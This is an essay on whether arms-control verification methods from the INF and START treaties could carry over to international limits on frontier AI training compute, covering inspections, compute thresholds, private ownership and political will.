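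If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to see more to detect a violation. If armed forces and companies use the technology everywhere, inspectors will also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Someone who visits a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may learn how its best power systems work. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be easiest when the two versions are easy to tell apart and the technology has few uses. They expect a "dead zone" when the versions are hard to tell apart and the technology has many uses, because states then need intrusive inspections but cannot tolerate them.

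A scale that compares military uses of a technology with civilian ones has to be extended somewhat to compare nuclear Tomahawks with conventional ones, or frontier training with other computing.

| Item | What inspectors must tell apart | How easily | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF missiles | Banned missiles from civilian goods | Easily | Armed forces, for many missions |
| Tomahawk | Nuclear missiles from conventional ones | With difficulty | The navy, on ships with many other jobs |
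| AI clusters | Frontier training from other computing | With difficulty | Companies, scientists and armed forces |

Vaynman and Volpe rate cruise missiles as easy to distinguish, with many military uses and few civilian ones. This fits the INF missiles only because the ban covered conventional GLCMs as well as nuclear ones. If the drafters had exempted conventional GLCMs, inspectors would have had to tell warheads apart, and the same missile would have been hard to distinguish. How easy a technology is to distinguish therefore depends on the rule as well as the hardware. The missiles' many military uses still caused a problem. According to Vaynman and Volpe, officials on both sides worried that inspectors would observe other weapons and factories, and ending the inspections after 13 years limited that risk. It also meant that neither side had a right to inspect when the 9M729 appeared.

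The Tomahawk does badly on three of the four tests of distinguishability. Its nuclear and conventional versions had the same outside dimensions, came from the same programme and went to sea in the same launchers. Only the fourth test, conversion, helped inspectors, because changing a missile from one version to the other required a depot. The Navy also used its ships for many purposes, which made inspections on board unwelcome. The Tomahawk therefore belongs in the dead zone, and the superpowers never agreed on a verified limit.

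AI clusters are perhaps a borderline case for verification. Inspectors would have almost nothing to measure if a rule required them to separate military from civilian use. Frontier training is somewhat easier to recognise because it occupies thousands of linked chips for days or weeks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places frontier computing between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Cost also helps a little, because it limits how many organisations own large clusters. At $30,000 a chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion, excluding the building.

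The theory fits its cases well, but Vaynman and Volpe had only 29 of them, drawn from 24 weapon technologies, some studied in more than one period. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those, motor vehicles, has no listed attempt at an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not test anything like a limit on chips. Their forecast that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" is mainly about military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in their code, while inspectors checking a rule about large clusters would have more to count.

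### Measure by measure

The INF Treaty and the START talks produced or considered seven measures that have some counterpart in computing.

| Missile measure | Computing counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Class ban | Forbid chips above a set speed, or clusters above a set size | Easy to check, but stops most civilian AI |
| Type rule | Treat all clusters with similar chips and links alike | Useful for deciding whom to monitor, too harsh as a ban |
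| Data exchange | Declare chips, sites, links and large jobs | Carries over well, with faster updates |
| Portal monitoring | Watch chip factories, and the doors and cables of data centres | Good for chips, unproven for data |
| Agreed reference measurement | Record the power draw of declared work | Weak, because new software changes the pattern |
| Random opening | Repeat randomly chosen jobs | Sound in principle, but needs a cluster both sides trust |
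| Tags | Unique identifiers and secret keys in chips | Good for new chips, harder for those already sold |

Declarations are useful even when they are false. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker explains that a single visit can expose a false site-by-site declaration, whereas disproving a national total requires knowledge of many sites. False statements may also contradict other records. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had bought a large amount of barite to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Similarly, an AI company that falsely claimed its chips had spent a year running weather forecasts would have to make that claim agree with its electricity bills and its staff's memories. The INF Treaty's six-monthly updates would be too slow for AI, though, because a cluster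 of 100,000 chips could complete six runs of 10²⁶ operations between updates.

The type rule would need softening. Applied literally, it would make every cluster of H200s in a country illegal once one such cluster had run a forbidden job. A penalty that large encourages denial, as the case of Russia's Iskander launchers showed. Under a milder version, any cluster with enough chips and fast enough links would count as capable of frontier training, and its owner would have to accept monitoring. This resembles the worst-case counting in SALT II, except that the owner would face inspections instead of losing part of an allowance.

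Portal monitoring suits advanced chips, which come from only a few factories, better than it would have suited sea-launched cruise missiles. But stationing inspectors at the gates permanently may not be worthwhile. Baker notes that the New START treaty of 2010 dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and finds that international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. For AI, the paper proposes continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud services, with visits to investigate anything odd.

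Fujimoto and Benz, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the neutron test on the SS-25 as a physical measurement that trained experts could check against an objective standard. They see nothing comparable for AI. They are mainly concerned with predicting harmful behaviour. Recognising a training run is easier, but power readings from clusters have not yet matched the neutron test even for that.

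### Conversion by command

Converting a Tomahawk required a depot, where inspectors could have watched for it, but an operator can switch a cluster from serving customers to training in minutes, from anywhere with access to its controls.

What helps inspectors is the length of the job. They can stop a forbidden run only if

time between checks + time to analyse them + time to respond < time to convert + length of the run.

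Conversion accounted for most of the time a missile violation would take, whereas the run accounts for nearly all of it with clusters. The IAEA similarly schedules inspections of nuclear material to detect a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon. According to Baker, it typically visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips need 29 days for 10²⁶ operations, so an operator could start the day after a monthly visit and finish before the next one. A million chips would need less than three days. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor large clusters continuously.

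An operator can also pause a prohibited training run by saving the half-trained model, do permitted work while inspectors are in the building, and resume training after they leave. A half-converted missile, by contrast, would still be in the depot during the inspection. Short-notice visits are therefore much less useful for a cluster than they were for a missile base, unless inspectors can also examine records of what ran before they arrived.

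Late detection is also a bigger problem with AI than with missiles. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model is finished and copied "provides information, not a warning". If inspectors had found a hidden SS-20 in 1990, the Soviet Union could have cut it up in front of them, but a finished model can be copied onto ordinary drives, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

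### A threshold that loses its meaning

The INF Treaty's range limits stayed relevant for as long as the treaty lasted, because a missile that could fly 480 kilometres in 1987 could fly no farther in 2019 unless somebody rebuilt it. A compute threshold becomes outdated as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

Estimates differ widely on how fast the computing needed for a given AI capability falls. Scher and Thiergart used a threefold gain each year, so a run that needed 10,000 H100s would need about 1,000 two years later. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. They estimated models' capabilities from many benchmarks, then checked the result by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold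 to sixtyfold.

If the yearly gain is *g*, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ

after *t* years.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | Chips that could do this in a year | Time until 100 chips could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 880 | 4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 220 | 2.4 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 3 | 1.1 years |

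A hundred chips fit in a shipping container, which is unlikely to be recognisable as a data centre in satellite images. The last column of the table is a rough guide, because it assumes that each gain continues at the same rate and that everyone learns of it. A cheater without access to the newest methods would have to wait longer. Still, even at the slowest rate, the chips in one container would be enough to reach the capability in less than half the time that INF inspections lasted.

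Total computing power is also growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint, assumes that it doubles every six months. Together with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this would make any fixed share of the world's computing 24 times as useful to a cheater each year. If a registry missed 1 per cent of the world's chips, and those chips needed two weeks to match the capability of today's 10²⁶ run, they would need only about 14 hours a year later. An agreement could slow this by limiting new chips, but stopping people from thinking of better algorithms would be much harder.

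The threshold may already be out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A rule with the threshold from Biden's executive order would not have covered most of them. The next day, LessWrong forum user backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, adding that the figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest could have used more. That is a fair correction, but the threshold is still inadequate if smaller runs also advanced the frontier.

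Negotiators could choose a lower threshold, but they would have to monitor many more owners. About 790 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year, compared with 7,900 for 10²⁶. Negotiators could also try to limit capability directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories commit to limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is closer to a missile's range than a count of operations is, because it measures the result instead of the resources. Kaplan supports shared measures of this kind but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. To check the number, a rival government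 would also have to test the model itself, which is what its owner most wants to protect.

Any threshold will need revision, so the procedure for changing it matters as much as the first number. Baker found that the IAEA's members could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Changes that every national legislature had to ratify took years longer, and many countries still have not accepted them. An AI agreement that put its threshold in the main text would probably be obsolete before the first amendment took effect.

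### Private owners and civilian uses

The governments that signed the INF Treaty owned the missiles, whereas most large AI clusters belong to companies. Fujimoto and Benz note that private firms may give little weight to national interests when they compete. A government would usually need a law before it could order a company to open its data centre to foreign inspectors.

Private ownership need not prevent inspection. Soviet inspectors lived outside a private company's plant in Utah, and the IAEA inspects many privately owned nuclear power stations. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and covers an entire industry that sells to almost everyone. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, according to Vaynman and Volpe, but the inspections are still intrusive. However, they threatened armed forces less because chemical weapons have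 a narrow military role. Governments expect AI to be useful in nearly everything their forces do.

Finding inspectors will also be harder. INF inspectors needed tape measures and Russian or English, but someone checking a training run has to understand how it works. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart, the OPCW, at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But an inspectorate needs few such people. If each of the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate cost $1 million a year, the total would be $232 million, which is more than the roughly $150 million the IAEA had for verification in 2022 but less than a tenth of the price of the chips in one large cluster.

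Mistaken suspicions would also do more harm with chips than with missiles. Opening a canister that held a permitted SS-25 took a little of its crew's time. If inspectors halted a cluster of 100,000 chips that rented for a hypothetical $2 an hour each, its owner would lose $4.8 million a day, and its customers might lose a service they relied on. An agreement would therefore need a way to investigate suspicions while permitted work continued.

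Companies would also fear falling behind competitors that nobody inspected. Non-nuclear states had the same fear about their power industries when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty did not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but they volunteered their own commercial plants for them, and Baker reports that this was critical in easing the concern. Equal inspections of American and Chinese companies might ease the same fear about AI. However, no inspection method can reduce the loss from computing that an agreement forbids.

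### Can preparation make the problem manageable?

In 2023, Baker listed the objections that states had raised to nuclear inspections, asked whether AI would make each one worse, and concluded with "qualified optimism". Governments would have to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers had already exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases. Companies would fear spying, but New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. Baker argued that the main difficulties would be ones governments had handled before, provided that researchers developed secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and governments started with a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

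The IAEA's first inspection system covered only research reactors and similar small plants. It later grew to include all declared nuclear facilities. After Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to inspected ones, many states also accepted searches for undeclared sites. By Baker's count, the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few states tried to cheat while those systems were in place.

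Baker's argument is weaker on the technical side because it mostly compares political objections and leaves the hardest technical problem to the first preparation. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control has "no obvious analogues" to verifying compliance from software, chips or models. Three years later, researchers have built promising detectors but have not shown that they work on a large cluster whose owner is a hostile government. The best defence of Baker's view is that it was always conditional. Governments have spent far less on this research than they spent on monitoring missiles, so slow progress does not show that the task is impossible.

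In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) concluded from five international arrangements, among them the IAEA and START, that verification is essential. Their strongest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union ratified it and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees. Western governments understood the programme only after defectors described it in 1989 and 1992.

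A programme of 50,000 people is hard to hide from inspectors who can interview staff and turn up at short notice, and even weak inspections would have forced this one to spread out and slow down. Inspectors might still have missed much of it, since laboratories are easy to disguise. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol partly because it thought a cheater could still hide work in undeclared facilities.

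Wasil and colleagues also warn that detection may achieve little without enforcement. The IAEA and the OPCW can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can block action there, as Russia did over Syria's chemical weapons. China and the United States both have vetoes, so if either broke an AI agreement, the other's main remedy would be to stop complying as well. The United States did this in response to Russia's 9M729 missile, and the INF Treaty ended.

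### Does verification follow political will?

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was, using measures such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026 on the arms control database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. START I scored 58.69, New START 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the paper attributes to the politics of the negotiations. The superpowers accepted strict inspections of each other because both wanted them and both could insist on them.

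The scores are useful for ranking treaties, but the method is less precise than the decimals suggest. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and their online tool lets users change them. The scores also describe what a treaty provided for, not whether it worked. The INF Treaty came third even though its inspections ended 18 years before the treaty did.

For AI, the same group expects governments to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by agreed events more readily than deep access to systems and training data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues are also cautious, calling dual use "structurally harder" for AI because the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that it avoids this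 judgement, but it does so only while the threshold still corresponds to the danger.

A third Uppsala group looked at 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, according to Wan, Tefera and colleagues in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They conclude that verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Since that moment has passed, they suggest that willing states write rules for autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers, as 111 states did with cluster munitions. That approach would not work for limits on frontier training, because it would leave out the two leading AI powers, the United States and China.

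Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agreement is feasible, which includes whether it can be verified, from whether states want it. They note that most countries have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, because they are more useful. If frontier AI is as valuable as its developers believe, better inspections may not persuade anyone to give it up. The INF Treaty suggests that a government may still surrender something valuable if its rival's version worries it enough. Reagan gave up conventional GLCMs, over Weinberger's objections, as part of a deal that removed the SS-20s.

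Daley makes the most developed case that politics decides how much verification is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. In 1987, under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to 20 visits a year to its missile sites and to 30 Americans living beside the missile plant at Votkinsk.

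Daley adds that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A series of routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's supply of computing is, and better AI would extract more from the same reports. The inspected side would then release less, leaving more uncertainty that opponents of the agreement could use to demand still more access. Daley suggests designing each check so that the inspected side can see exactly what information left the building.

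There is also some historical evidence for the opposite view, that technology limits what political will can achieve. Between 1987 and 1989, the superpowers signed the INF Treaty and began inspecting each other's missiles, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons in the same years failed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and American officials would not let Soviet inspectors see American satellites. The comparison is imperfect, because Reagan also wanted to protect his missile-defence programme, but a general wish for arms control was clearly not enough to produce an agreement on these weapons.

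Owners can sometimes make their technology easier to check. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union fired its missiles and space rockets from similar launch pads. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. American negotiators then stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. AI companies could similarly train their largest models in separate data centres and serve customers from clusters with slow links between groups of chips.

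Governments' interest in an agreement may depend on what they expect from a lead in AI. Daley reasons that if a few months' advantage could become permanent, the leader has no reason to let anyone watch. If each side expects the other to catch up, both gain from knowing when the other starts a very large training run. An agreement could begin with advance notice of runs above a threshold, without forbidding any of them. These notices would also give Baker's limited first system something useful to check.

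The technical work on verification has to start before governments decide what to do. An international group of seismologists and other scientists spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a container of a hundred chips could match a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today, long before another twenty-year programme had finished.
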